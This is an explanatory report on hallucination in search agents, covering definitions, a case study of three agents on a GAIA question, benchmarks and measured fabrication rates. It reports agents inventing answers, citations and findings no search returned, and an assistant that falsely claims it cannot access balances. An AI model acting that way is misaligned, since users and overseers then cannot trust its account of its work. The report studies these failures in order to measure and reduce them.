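# Hallucination in search agents answering multi-step questions

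## What is a search agent, and when is its answer a hallucination?

A search agent is a language model that calls search or browsing tools one or more times before answering a question, whereas an ordinary chatbot can answer entirely from what it learned in training. The agent can use the results of one search to decide what to search for next. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer search agents under the name "deep research", and academic groups train smaller ones to study how they behave.

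Language models sometimes confidently state false or invented things, which researchers call hallucination. Search agents are appealing partly because they can take facts from sources instead of inventing them. But an agent may still run several searches, find nothing useful and state an answer anyway. Multi-step (or "multi-hop") questions leave more room for this because their answers depend on several facts, some of which the agent must find before it can look up the others. If the agent can't find one of these facts, it may invent it.

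### The loop

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a search agent from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model made by Alibaba, and gave it a simple two-step question like this one: in what city and state was the singer who launched the women's perfume Curious born? The agent first reasoned about what it needed to find, then searched for the perfume. The search engine returned an encyclopedia page that names the singer as Britney Spears. The agent then searched for Spears's birthplace and got a biography that gives it as McComb, Mississippi. It ran one more search, on the location of McComb, which added nothing it needed, and answered "McComb, Mississippi".

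The agent could not have written its second query at the start, because the question never mentions Spears. The ability to base later queries on earlier results sets a search agent apart from the older method of retrieval-augmented generation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version of that method as retrieving documents once and then writing once. A single search on the perfume question would probably find the perfume and miss the birthplace.

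The model only writes text, and a program around it runs the searches. When the model writes a query between two agreed markers, the program pauses it, sends the query to a search engine, pastes the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. If the model writes neither a proper query nor a proper answer, the program inserts the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model continues. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between the answer markers or reaches its limit on actions.

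A turn is one cycle of writing, calling a tool and receiving the result. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including all its reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a sequence of units, each containing a thought, an action and an observation. The perfume trajectory has three such turns followed by an answer. Researchers count turns differently. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats a turn as exactly one tool call and does not count the final answer, while some other systems let an agent make several calls in one turn.

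Almost every system sets a turn limit, the largest number of turns the agent may take on one question. These limits vary widely. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions, even though their prompt permitted unlimited searches. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) allowed eight search calls, after which the program prompted the agent to give its final answer immediately. Yen and colleagues allowed up to 150 tool calls in their own system.

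An agent's tool-use horizon is the number of tool calls it tends to make before answering, which can be far below the number it is allowed. With the limit at 150, Yen and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 Flash, an open model, averaged 51.8 calls on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts on the web, and only 5.2 on a set of difficult health questions. Raising the limit does not directly help an agent that habitually stops after five calls.

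The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Everything the agent writes and everything the tools return accumulates there. Yen and colleagues found that agents that paste in the full contents of every search result often fill the context window before they run out of turns.

The agent also has parametric memory, which is what a model can recall from training without looking anything up. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Jin and colleagues gave the perfume question to a comparison model that had learned to reason but had no search tool. It wrote that the singer was Beyoncé, born in Houston, Texas, and answered "Houston". A search agent draws on the same kind of memory while it reads. It writes recalled and retrieved facts together, and the wording of its answer may not show which kind the answer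 rests on.

### How search agents are made

The simplest way to make a search agent is to prompt an existing model. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a large Google model six worked examples in which thoughts, searches and results alternate, and the model continued the pattern on new questions with no further training. Another way is to train a model to imitate recorded trajectories. Many recent agents go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times (five, in one version of Search-R1), a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In Search-R1, it is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores individual steps instead.

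This kind of training works well on the measure it rewards, which is matching the reference answer. Across seven sets of questions, Jin and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter agent did so 43% of the time on average, compared with 30% for a model of the same size that retrieved once. But their reward doesn't depend on the evidence, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer found on a page.

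### Support is not the same as correctness

Here, a hallucination is a statement or answer that the evidence in the agent's trajectory does not support, regardless of whether it is true. The table below applies this definition to the perfume question. Jin and colleagues' agent answered "McComb" (top left), and their model without search answered "Houston". The other cases are hypothetical.

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Abstention |
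|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the trajectory | Sound answer: "McComb, Mississippi", read in Spears's biography | Faithful report of a false page: "Kentwood, Louisiana", copied from a fan page that has the birthplace wrong | Needless abstention: the agent has read the biography but reports that it found no birthplace |
| No evidence in the trajectory | Lucky guess: "McComb, Mississippi", recalled from training after the searches returned only perfume shops | Fabricated wrong answer: "Houston", because the model took the singer to be Beyoncé | Justified abstention: the searches returned only perfume shops, and the agent reports that it did not find the answer |

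The two answers in the bottom row are hallucinations. "Houston" is a clear case, but the lucky guess is more debatable because the user gets the right city.

Such guesses are common, and they may be more than luck. Chandradevan and colleagues took questions that an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages could answer, then removed every passage that would answer them. With an ordinary search tool, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 still answered 37% of these questions correctly on average. No passage they saw contained the answer, so it can only have come from memory. A user who just wants a trivia answer has little reason to object to these correct answers, but the same two models gave wrong or hedged answers to about 46% of the questions and almost never declined to answer. A reader who assumes that an answer rests on the search results cannot tell the correct recollections from the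 wrong ones.

As early as 2022, Yao and colleagues read 50 trajectories in which their prompted agent had reached the correct answer and found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of them. The figure was 14% for the same model reasoning without search. These are small samples (three cases and seven), but they show that a score based only on final answers will count some hallucinations as successes.

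In the reverse case, the agent accurately reports a false page. The answer is wrong, but the error comes from the page or the choice of page. This calls for a different remedy, because a check that compares the answer with the retrieved text would catch "Houston" but miss "Kentwood", which matches the text.

A trajectory supports an answer only if it contains evidence that the answer is correct, not just the answer's words. In one of Jin and colleagues' failed cases, the question was who won a particular season of *The Rap Game*, a television contest. The agent's search returned a page about a woman who had won a different programme, *Flavor of Love 2*, and the agent named her as the winner. Nothing in the trajectory showed that she had won *The Rap Game*. Chandradevan and colleagues similarly found that when agents hallucinated on questions that the index could not answer, 65% of their answers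 copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. The support for an answer to a multi-step question may be spread across several pages. The perfume page identifies Spears and the biography gives her birthplace, and both are needed to answer the question.

Abstention means reporting that the answer was not found instead of giving one. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate kind of final output, alongside the possible answers, with wording such as "not enough information". An agent that abstains asserts no answer, so it cannot hallucinate one. Abstaining is not always right, though, because an agent that abstained on every question would be useless.

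An agent can also give a false reason for abstaining. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank assistant whose lookup tool returns a garbled account balance. An honest assistant would report that the value was unreadable, but another might say that it cannot access account balances, which is false because its tool exists to look them up. Sethi and colleagues call this an unfaithful refusal and count it as dishonest, even though the assistant did not invent a balance.

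### Fabrication, misattribution and invented tool calls

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unsupported statement. Fabrication is a claim that nothing in the recorded trajectory supports. Misattribution is a claim that the cited document does not support, though another document the agent retrieved may. If the perfume agent had cited the perfume page for Spears's birthplace, that would be misattribution, because the fact is in the biography. "Houston" would be fabrication whatever page the agent cited.

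Zhan and colleagues distinguish misattribution from fabrication with a two-round check. They split the agent's report into single claims and compare each one with the documents it cites. If a claim fails, they compare it in a second round with every document the agent retrieved. They record a misattribution if any of those documents supports the claim and a fabrication if none does. Claims that the agent makes partway through its research often have no citation, so they compare these with the whole retrieval history in the first round. In the second, they check whether the claim is consistent with earlier claims that passed.

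Commercial agents do not always show everything they read. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the trajectories from what the companies' web pages displayed, so they may have missed pages that an agent read. A fabrication in this sense is therefore a claim with no support in the visible record, and an outside researcher can rarely establish more than that.

Agents can also invent citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts a cited web address that does not exist as a fabrication even if the claim attached to it is true, so the claim and its citation need separate checks.

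An invented answer also differs from an invented or faulty tool call. An agent might call a tool that does not exist, fill in the wrong arguments, or skip a search that the question required. Liu and colleagues put errors such as wrong arguments and missing calls into a category of their own, tool-use hallucination. In the bank example, by contrast, the call is perfectly valid. The assistant asks the right tool for the right account, gets garbage back, and may then announce a balance of $4,182.30. Sethi and colleagues built their tests around this situation so that they could study the answer separately from the call. Search agents do something similar when they report findings that no search returned. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced Search-R1's results with a message that nothing reliable had turned up. After four such messages in a row and nothing else, the agent wrote: "I found out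 that the father of Laertes is Polonius." The searches took place, but the finding did not. (Polonius is indeed the father of Laertes in *Hamlet*, so this statement belongs with the lucky guesses.)

### Other meanings of the word

Many papers use "hallucination" more loosely. Liu and colleagues label a trajectory as hallucinated whenever its answer is coherent and plausible but differs from the reference answer. This matches the support-based definition on answers that are correct and supported, and on fabricated wrong ones. Unlike that definition, it does not count a lucky guess as a hallucination, but it does count an answer that faithfully reports a false page.

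Under the looser sense, any fault in the scoring also affects which answers count as hallucinations. One question in Jin and colleagues' tests asks for the title of the rock band Weezer's first studio album. The agent read a page describing a self-titled album often referred to as "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the exact-match score was zero. The page supports the agent's answer, which is arguably right, though Jin and colleagues present this as a case of an agent misled by irrelevant passages. Yao and colleagues examined 50 answers from their own agent that had been scored as wrong, and found that 29% were right but worded slightly differently from the reference.

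The reported hallucination rate can depend heavily on the definition. Chandradevan and colleagues also use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer, but they report correct answers from memory separately. On their unanswerable multi-step questions, Claude Opus 5.5 with the ordinary search tool gave wrong answers 49.7% of the time and correct answers from memory 41.3% of the time. Counting every unsupported answer as a hallucination, instead of only wrong answers, would therefore raise the rate from about 50% to as high as 91%.

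Some definitions are wider still. Zhan and colleagues include "intent hallucination", where an agent ignores part of the user's request, even if everything it writes has a source. Because definitions vary this much, each result in the following sections comes with the definition of hallucination it uses.

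## What does a fabricated answer look like from the first search to the last?

The perfume question needed only two useful searches. On a harder question, an agent has more chances to write something its sources don't support, and its later searches may build on the mistake. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) follows three search agents through one such question. Only ASearcher, which Gao and colleagues built, found the correct answer.

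Gao and colleagues write that one of the failing agents had "severe hallucinations", meaning that it drew conclusions its search results did not support. This is close to the definition in the previous section, so we can look for the point where each agent's text first went beyond its evidence.

### The question

The question comes from GAIA, a set of test questions for general-purpose AI assistants. The agent has to name the animal that appears both in papers by two people, one of them Olga Tapia, on a species of bacterium and in a 2021 article. The bacterium is described only as the "alvei" species of a genus named for Copenhagen. The article, which the species' Wikipedia page cites, is about a "multicenter, randomized, double-blind study".

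Gao and colleagues count four unknowns: the species, the 2021 article and the two papers. The path to the answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Work out which species the question means.
2. Open its Wikipedia page and find the 2021 article among the references.
3. Find the two people's papers on the species.
4. List the animals in all three documents and keep what they have in common.

The agent has to identify the species first, because until then "a 2021 article" could be any article from that year. Hafnia is the Latin name for Copenhagen, so the species is *Hafnia alvei*, which lives in the human gut. An agent that ignored the Copenhagen clue and searched only for "alvei" might instead find *Paenibacillus alvei*, a bacterium connected with a disease of honey bees, and end up with the wrong animal.

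The 2021 article appears to be *The Probiotic Strain H. alvei HA4597® Improves Weight Loss in Overweight Subjects*, which covers a 12-week trial in 236 overweight people. It mentions animals only in passing, which makes the last step hard. The abstract describes earlier experiments in "rodent models of obesity", so an agent that stopped at that phrase would have to guess between mice and rats. Other animals also turn up during the search, and Gao and colleagues give "pigs" as an example of a misleading answer. They point out that a general summary of each page is not enough, because the agent needs every animal that each document mentions.

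The correct answer is mice.

### Search-R1 draws conclusions too early

Search-R1-32B is a larger version of the agent that answered the perfume question. An agent could start that question by searching for the perfume, but it needed to start this one with the genus. Search-R1-32B did not split this question into parts. Gao and colleagues report that it instead sent ambiguous queries with too many unknowns at once.

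Such queries tend to fail because no single page covers the whole question. One page might explain where the name *Hafnia* comes from, and another might describe the weight-loss trial. A query that mentions both Copenhagen and a double-blind study could easily return Danish medical trials unrelated to the bacterium.

The agent then drew conclusions that its results did not support, and it never resolved all the unknowns. The hallucination began with the first of these conclusions. The vague queries before it were mistakes but not hallucinations, because a query does not assert anything. A program that compared the agent's claims with its sources would therefore find nothing wrong until the first conclusion, even though the attempt had been going badly since the first search.

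An error at this stage can also be hard to spot later. Suppose an agent wrongly decided that the bacterium was *Paenibacillus alvei*. It could then find real pages about honey bees and report them accurately, so the only unsupported statement would be the one that identified the bacterium. Someone who checked only the final answer against the last page the agent read could miss the error.

### Search-o1 finds the documents but misreads them

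Search-o1 got much further. It uses QwQ-32B, an open model that Alibaba trained to reason at length before answering. Its developers prompted it to use the tools, without any training specific to search. It made many tool calls and found all four unknowns (the species, the 2021 article and the two papers), which left only the comparison to make.

Search-o1 failed at the comparison. According to Gao and colleagues, it visited many websites after each query but missed key information in them, which led it to an incorrect conclusion. That conclusion was the first point where its text went beyond its evidence. It later found information that pointed directly to the correct answer, but the earlier conclusion still misled it, and it could not verify that conclusion.

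This kind of hallucination is less obvious than an invented fact. Suppose the answer must be an animal that appears in all three documents, and an agent answers "pigs" after finding them in only one. That document isn't enough to support the answer, but a simple check for the word "pigs" in the retrieved text would pass it. A better check would have to account for the claim about all three documents and look in each of them.

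An agent can keep a wrong conclusion even after finding evidence against it. One likely reason is that its earlier conclusions usually stay in the context window, alongside the material from the web. A short, confident sentence the agent wrote ten turns ago may influence what it writes next more than one relevant word in a long page does. More searching does not necessarily help, because the agent reads each new page with the wrong conclusion already in its context.

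### ASearcher makes a guess and then checks it

ASearcher uses the same underlying model as Search-o1, but Gao and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning on search tasks. It split the question into precise queries, opened one website at a time, and summarised all the relevant information from each. It also listed the candidate answers and examined each one. Listing the candidates guards against Search-o1's mistake, because an animal on the list stays available for comparison even if another looks more promising at first.

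To find out which animals Tapia's paper mentioned, ASearcher searched for "Olga Tapia Hafnia alvei animal studies". The results gave no clear answer. The agent then inferred from the other person's paper that the animals were mice.

Gao and colleagues present this inference as a strength, and it did lead to the correct answer. But it is also where ASearcher's text first went beyond its evidence, because one person's paper on a bacterium is not evidence of which animals appear in someone else's paper. If the agent had stopped there, its answer would have been correct but only partly supported.

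The agent then spent further turns checking its earlier conclusions before it reported the answer. "Mice" is fully supported only if those checks found mice in Tapia's paper itself. Even if they didn't, the agent tried to check its inference, whereas Search-o1 kept relying on a conclusion it had not managed to verify.

The final score cannot show this difference, because "mice" is also easy to guess. Mice are among the most common laboratory animals, and a search for the bacterium could return *Commensal Hafnia alvei strain reduces food intake and fat mass*, a paper whose full title also mentions "obese mice". An agent that guessed "mice" from this title alone would get the same score as one that had compared all three documents.

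### Does the turn limit explain the difference?

Gao and colleagues suggest that Search-R1 failed because its developers set a small turn limit during training, such as 4, so the agent learned to use tools over only a few turns. Gao's team trained ASearcher with a limit of 128.

The explanation is plausible, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that fits within the call limit. Answering the GAIA question from evidence would probably take at least five calls: one to identify the genus, one to open the Wikipedia page, and one for each of the three documents. With a limit of four, an agent could never complete a five-call search in training, although it might still earn the reward by guessing.

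However, the three agents differ in much more than their turn limits:

| | Search-R1-32B | Search-o1 | ASearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Qwen2.5 family | QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B |
| Training for search | Reinforcement learning | None | Reinforcement learning |
| Turn limit in training | About 4 | Not applicable | 128 |
| Training questions | Standard question sets | Not applicable | Hard questions from standard sets, plus harder synthetic ones |
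| Tools in its usual design | Search engine | Search engine and browser | Search engine and browser |

Search-R1 and ASearcher differ in almost every row, and several of these differences could explain the result even if the turn limit had no effect.

Search-R1 may have failed on this question because it lacked a browser. An agent that sees only short passages from a search engine cannot list every animal in a scientific paper, however many turns it has. Gao and colleagues describe Search-R1 as having no browsing ability, but they also write that all the agents in their experiments used the same tools, so it may have had a browser. Even if it did, its training had given it no practice in using one.

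The underlying model matters too. Search-o1 made many tool calls with no search training, so a long horizon does not have to come from training with a high turn limit. It still reached a wrong conclusion, so more turns may be necessary for a question like this one, but they were not sufficient.

If an agent can answer most of its training questions after one or two searches, training does little to teach it to make ten. Gao and colleagues started with about 304,000 questions from two standard multi-step sets and kept 16,000. They removed questions that were too easy for a trained model, that it could not solve, or that it answered after at most one search. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Tencent, used ASearcher's synthetic questions to train a smaller agent that reliably searches ten or more times, and they call such training data critical.

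Gao and colleagues later isolated the effect of the turn limit by changing it and keeping everything else the same. According to Papernotes' *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, a summary of the 2026 conference version of their work, they took a partly trained ASearcher and continued its training under several conditions. With a turn limit of 128 and their own hard questions, the agent averaged 26.6 tool calls per attempt during training. When they cut the limit to 10, the average was 3.5. This is good evidence that a low limit leads to a short horizon.

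But the training questions had an equally large effect. When the agent was trained on questions from another research project, with the limit still at 128, it averaged only 4.1 calls. Search-R1 had both a low limit and fairly easy questions, so either alone could have kept its horizon short.

These figures measure how much the agent searched, not whether it hallucinated. A short search does not have to end in an unsupported claim. Search-R1 could have reported after four turns that it had not identified the species. The turn limit may help explain why it did not find the answer, but it does not explain why the agent stated conclusions anyway.

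The case study also covers only one question, which Gao and colleagues chose for its difficulty and used to introduce their own agent. It shows that an agent can draw conclusions before finding the evidence, or find the evidence and misread it. It cannot show how common either error is, or even how each agent usually handles this question, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. When Gao and colleagues ran each agent four times on 103 GAIA questions, Search-o1 was correct on 48% of attempts but answered 67% of the questions correctly at least once. ASearcher did better but still failed on about 41% of attempts, and a case study of one of those failures would make it look much less careful.

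## How is fabrication measured, and how common is it?

Most researchers test search agents by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, ignoring how the agent reached it. This is a reasonable way to rank agents by accuracy, but it gives little idea of how often they fabricate answers. A few newer tests also examine the agent's trajectory or the sources it cites.

### Benchmarks that mark only the final answer

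Researchers test search agents on standard sets of questions called benchmarks. Eight of them come up again and again:

| Benchmark | What the questions require |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from two Wikipedia articles |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Following or comparing relations across Wikipedia articles, such as who a film director's father was |
| MuSiQue | Answering a chain of two to four linked questions in which it is hard to skip a step |
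| Bamboogle | Answering two-step questions that a popular search engine got wrong |
| FRAMES | Combining facts from as many as 15 Wikipedia articles, sometimes with arithmetic |
| GAIA | Completing tasks for a general assistant, which may involve web pages, files and calculation |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Planning, searching and combining evidence for questions in Chinese |
| BrowseComp | Finding an obscure fact on the web from several indirect clues |

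Scores on the same benchmark are often not comparable. *ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the test conditions of seven earlier projects. Some agents searched a 2018 or 2019 copy of Wikipedia, and others searched the live internet. Some projects required the exact words of the reference answer, while others let a language model judge whether the answer matched.

The strongest models now answer most BrowseComp questions correctly. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, according to jc-aiwiki, which reproduces Anthropic's results. On a recent 100-question version of xbench-DeepSearch, *Bathys* lists 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 84% for GPT-5.5.

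Most of these scores come from the developers, who use different tools and budgets. Some also report the best of several settings. OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores "are the maximum at any effort" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Scores also depend on the program that runs the model. Chen and colleagues' own 27-billion-parameter agent scored 80.5% on BrowseComp with a program that had the model check its own trajectory after each attempt and try again if the check failed.

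A BrowseComp score of 88% means 12% of the answers did not match the reference. Those answers could be fabrications, misread pages, honest reports of failure, or even correct answers missing from the reference. The 88% could also include lucky guesses.

### What answer marking misses

Lucky guesses are a serious problem on older benchmarks because models remember much of Wikipedia, as the experiment with missing passages showed. BrowseComp's answers are more obscure, but its questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. An agent may also come across the benchmark's answers while it searches. Chen and colleagues therefore blocked all pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and filtered out search results that repeated the question or revealed the answer.

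Answer marking also counts an honest "not found" as a failure. Suppose two agents each find the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One reports that it could not find the other 40. The other invents 40 answers, three of which happen to be right. The agent that invented answers scores 63 and the honest one scores 60, even though a user would probably prefer the honest one.

Finally, a supported answer can be marked wrong because the reference lists only one of several valid answers. One BrowseComp question asks for an actor with two children who was born in the 1950s and whose father was born in the 1920s. It also gives date ranges for two marriages and for the founding of a school the actor attended. The reference answer is Rishi Kapoor, but Chen and colleagues found that Matthew Modine also fits every clue if an acting studio counts as a school.

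Question writers can easily miss other valid answers to a hard question, because they often start with one answer and work backwards to a set of clues. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question that asks when a film came out and describes three of its actors by their other roles. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them have made several films together, but all three appear together only in *The Dark Knight Rises*, so the answer is 2012. To be sure of that, the question writer has to compare three complete filmographies. With vaguer clues, such as a decade of birth, no one can check every possible candidate.

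Such errors are probably too rare to change the rankings much. Chen and colleagues list eight problem entries out of BrowseComp's 1,266, and seven of those involve only spelling, punctuation or a different name for the same thing. But they came across these entries while marking their own agent's answers, so there may be more.

### Partial repairs

BrowseComp asks the agent to state its confidence along with each answer, then calculates a calibration error, the typical gap between how confident the agent is and how often it is right. If an agent is 90% confident in each of 100 answers but only 50 are correct, the gap is 40 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the agent states wrong answers too firmly. But a well-calibrated agent can still fabricate. If it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero, even if it invented all the wrong answers.

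Another approach is to fix the set of documents the agent can search. BrowseComp-Plus takes questions from BrowseComp and replaces the live web with a collection that includes the documents needed to answer them, so researchers can check whether the agent retrieved those documents. If the agent answered correctly without retrieving them, the answer probably came from memory or a guess. If it retrieved them and still answered wrongly, the problem was in the reading or reasoning.

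Li and colleagues built a benchmark called FictionalHot to keep models from answering from memory. They sampled questions from seven existing benchmarks and had GPT-5 replace the real people and things with invented ones, so that "Taylor Swift" became "Lila Starling". GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia-style pages about them with new facts, such as a different release year for an album. They then added these pages to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A model can't remember Lila Starling's albums, so it has to find the page or guess. This removes most lucky answers, but answers were still scored by exact match, so an agent that abstained would score no better than one that made something up.

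Questions with no answer test abstention more directly, because the only correct response is to report that there isn't one. A test needs to mix them with answerable questions, or an agent could get full marks by always declining. Some scores also account for abstention, such as precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct) and RA-F1.

All of these methods still assess mainly the agent's final answer. In the *Hafnia alvei* example, they could show that Search-o1 named the wrong animal, but not that it had found the right documents and drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

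### DeepHalluBench checks the whole trajectory

Zhan and colleagues built DeepHalluBench to find errors at every stage of an agent's research. A language model first splits the user's question into sub-questions, the agent's plans into single actions, and the agent's notes and final report into single claims. The model leaves out claims with words such as "might" or "likely", so hedged guesses may not be counted.

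Zhan and colleagues then look for four types of error, which they call the PING taxonomy after the types' initials. The perfume question from earlier can illustrate all four:

| Type | Hypothetical example | How they calculate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | The agent wrongly decides that the singer is Beyoncé, then searches for Beyoncé's birthplace | Actions based on earlier hallucinations ÷ all actions |
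| Intent | The agent looks for the perfume's ingredients, or never looks for the singer's birthplace | (Actions that stray from the request ÷ all actions) + (sub-questions it never addresses ÷ all sub-questions) |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves Spears's biography but relies on less relevant pages | Penalty for ignoring relevant passages ÷ estimated worst possible penalty |
| Grounding | The agent claims that the singer was born in Houston, which no page supports | (Fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims |

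Only grounding errors count as hallucination under the support-based definition. An agent that ignores a useful page or forgets part of the question has made a mistake, but it may not have stated anything unsupported.

The noise penalty is the most complicated part. The program groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by their relevance to the sub-questions. It treats a group as used if any passage in it supports one of the agent's claims. For each group that the agent ignored, the penalty is:

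(number of passages in the group × number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used) ÷ the group's rank

Suppose the agent ignored the second most relevant group, which had four passages, but used three less relevant groups. The penalty would be 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. If the ignored group had ranked twelfth and the agent had still used three groups below it, the penalty would be 4 × 3 ÷ 12 = 1. The program adds up these penalties and divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible result. The final score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a proportion, so a noise score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of claims were hallucinations.

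### How reliable is the checker?

Measuring fabrication depends most on the program that checks whether a document supports a claim. The program selects the five most relevant passages, and a small language model accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it. A larger model checks the remaining claims.

Zhan and colleagues tested this program on two sets of claims that people had already checked. It correctly judged 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, which were checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% of the scientific claims in SciFact-Open.

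Those sets do not test the other steps, such as splitting trajectories into units and judging actions. To check these, two trained annotators reviewed 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 units. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhan and colleagues used the annotators' corrections to revise the program's instructions, then repeated the process twice. The share of units with problems fell from 71% in the first round to 46% in the second and about 4% in the third. The last figure may make the program look better than it is, because the team appears to have used the same 20 trajectories each time.

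The remaining errors could make the measured fabrication rate too low or too high. The checker decides unclear cases in the agent's favor. It may also accept a claim made partway through the research as common knowledge, even if no document supports it, so it could miss some lucky guesses from memory. But pages missing from a commercial agent's visible record could make supported claims look fabricated.

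### The 100 tasks are unusually hard

DeepHalluBench has 50 tasks that call for a long report or other open-ended response and 50 that call for a short answer. Zhan and colleagues started with 322 candidate tasks from three existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp. They ran two open-source agents on all 322 and kept the 75 tasks with the highest average hallucination scores, 25 from each benchmark.

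Zhan and colleagues made each of the other 25 tasks by changing one detail in an answerable question so that nothing fits all the clues. For example, one question describes a town where a stonemason carved the badge of a ship that sank on Easter Sunday. In the altered version, the ship sank on Halloween. They spent about 30 minutes per question checking that the altered version had no answer.

This selection is useful for comparing how agents fail, because easy tasks might produce too few errors to study. However, the results are not everyday rates, because tasks chosen for making agents hallucinate will produce more hallucinations than tasks chosen at random.

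### Between 10% and 15% of claims were fabricated

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial agents and one open-source agent, Salesforce Deep Research:

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
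| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |

On these tasks, all six systems fabricated roughly one in ten to one in seven of their claims. These rates count every claim in the trajectory, including the agent's intermediate notes, so they are not the share of final answers that were fabricated. An agent could fabricate 10% of its claims and still give a supported answer, or fabricate a single claim that invalidates everything after it.

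Small differences between systems probably mean little. The checker was wrong about 5% of the time on FEVER and 13% on SciFact-Open, so it can't reliably distinguish fabrication rates of 10.6% and 11.0%. The larger differences are more informative. OpenAI's agent fabricated more than most but cited the wrong document least often. Salesforce's agent fabricated little but misattributed about twice as many claims as most of the others. A user who clicks on a citation and finds nothing relevant would have trouble telling whether the claim was fabricated or misattributed.

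The systems also differed in how much of the question they addressed. OpenAI's agent neglected about 4% of sub-questions, compared with 28% for Salesforce's. (The trajectories from Grok did not show its plans, so Zhan and colleagues could not score it on this.)

Zhan and colleagues identify the commercial systems by product, citing launch pages from 2025. The companies have since released stronger models, so the table does not cover the newest ones.

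### Questions with no answer

The 50 short-answer tasks consisted of 25 answerable questions and the 25 altered ones. Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and counted it as correct if either attempt was correct. On an altered question, the only correct response was to report that there was no answer.

| System | Accuracy on answerable questions | Accuracy on no-answer questions | Share of all 50 where it reported no answer |
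|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Grok | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Salesforce | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Salesforce's agent reported no answer on 80% of the no-answer questions and on 80% of all the questions, so it must have done the same on about 80% of the answerable ones. There is no sign that it could tell the two kinds of question apart, and it answered none of the answerable ones correctly. Gemini did not recognise any of the no-answer questions.

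A program that always replied "no answer" would have been correct on half of the 50 questions, better than every system in the table. The best overall score was Salesforce's 0.40.

Zhan and colleagues describe OpenAI and Perplexity as the only systems that could distinguish the two kinds of question. The figures support this better for OpenAI, whose agent reported no answer on about seven of the 25 no-answer questions and four of the 25 answerable ones. For Perplexity, the numbers are about eight and 13, so it declined the answerable questions *more* often. (These counts assume that the last column follows the same two-attempt rule as the others.)

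The altered questions are also a slightly unusual test of honesty. An agent might find the ship that sank on Easter Sunday and assume that the user got the date wrong. If it explained this, the user might find that more helpful than "no answer". But if it gave the answer without mentioning the date, it would be claiming that the ship fits the question when its evidence shows otherwise.

### Where the errors start

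An early mistake can lead an agent to make others, as with the hypothetical agent that settled on the wrong "alvei" bacterium. Zhan and colleagues looked for such chains in the trajectories of the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents, which showed enough of their intermediate work. They linked two errors if the earlier claim implied the later one, or if the agent acted on an earlier hallucination. They then divided each trajectory into three equal stages.

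For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain of further errors came in the first stage. Salesforce's agent had fewer of these errors early on, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last stage. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents need better ways to catch errors early.

That may be good advice, but the 57% figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. An error near the start has more text after it, and so more chances to be linked to something later. If two errors occur at random points, the chance that both fall in the last two of the three stages is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The earlier one would therefore fall in the first stage 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. A result just above 57% is close to this, so it could arise even if early errors are no more harmful than later ones.

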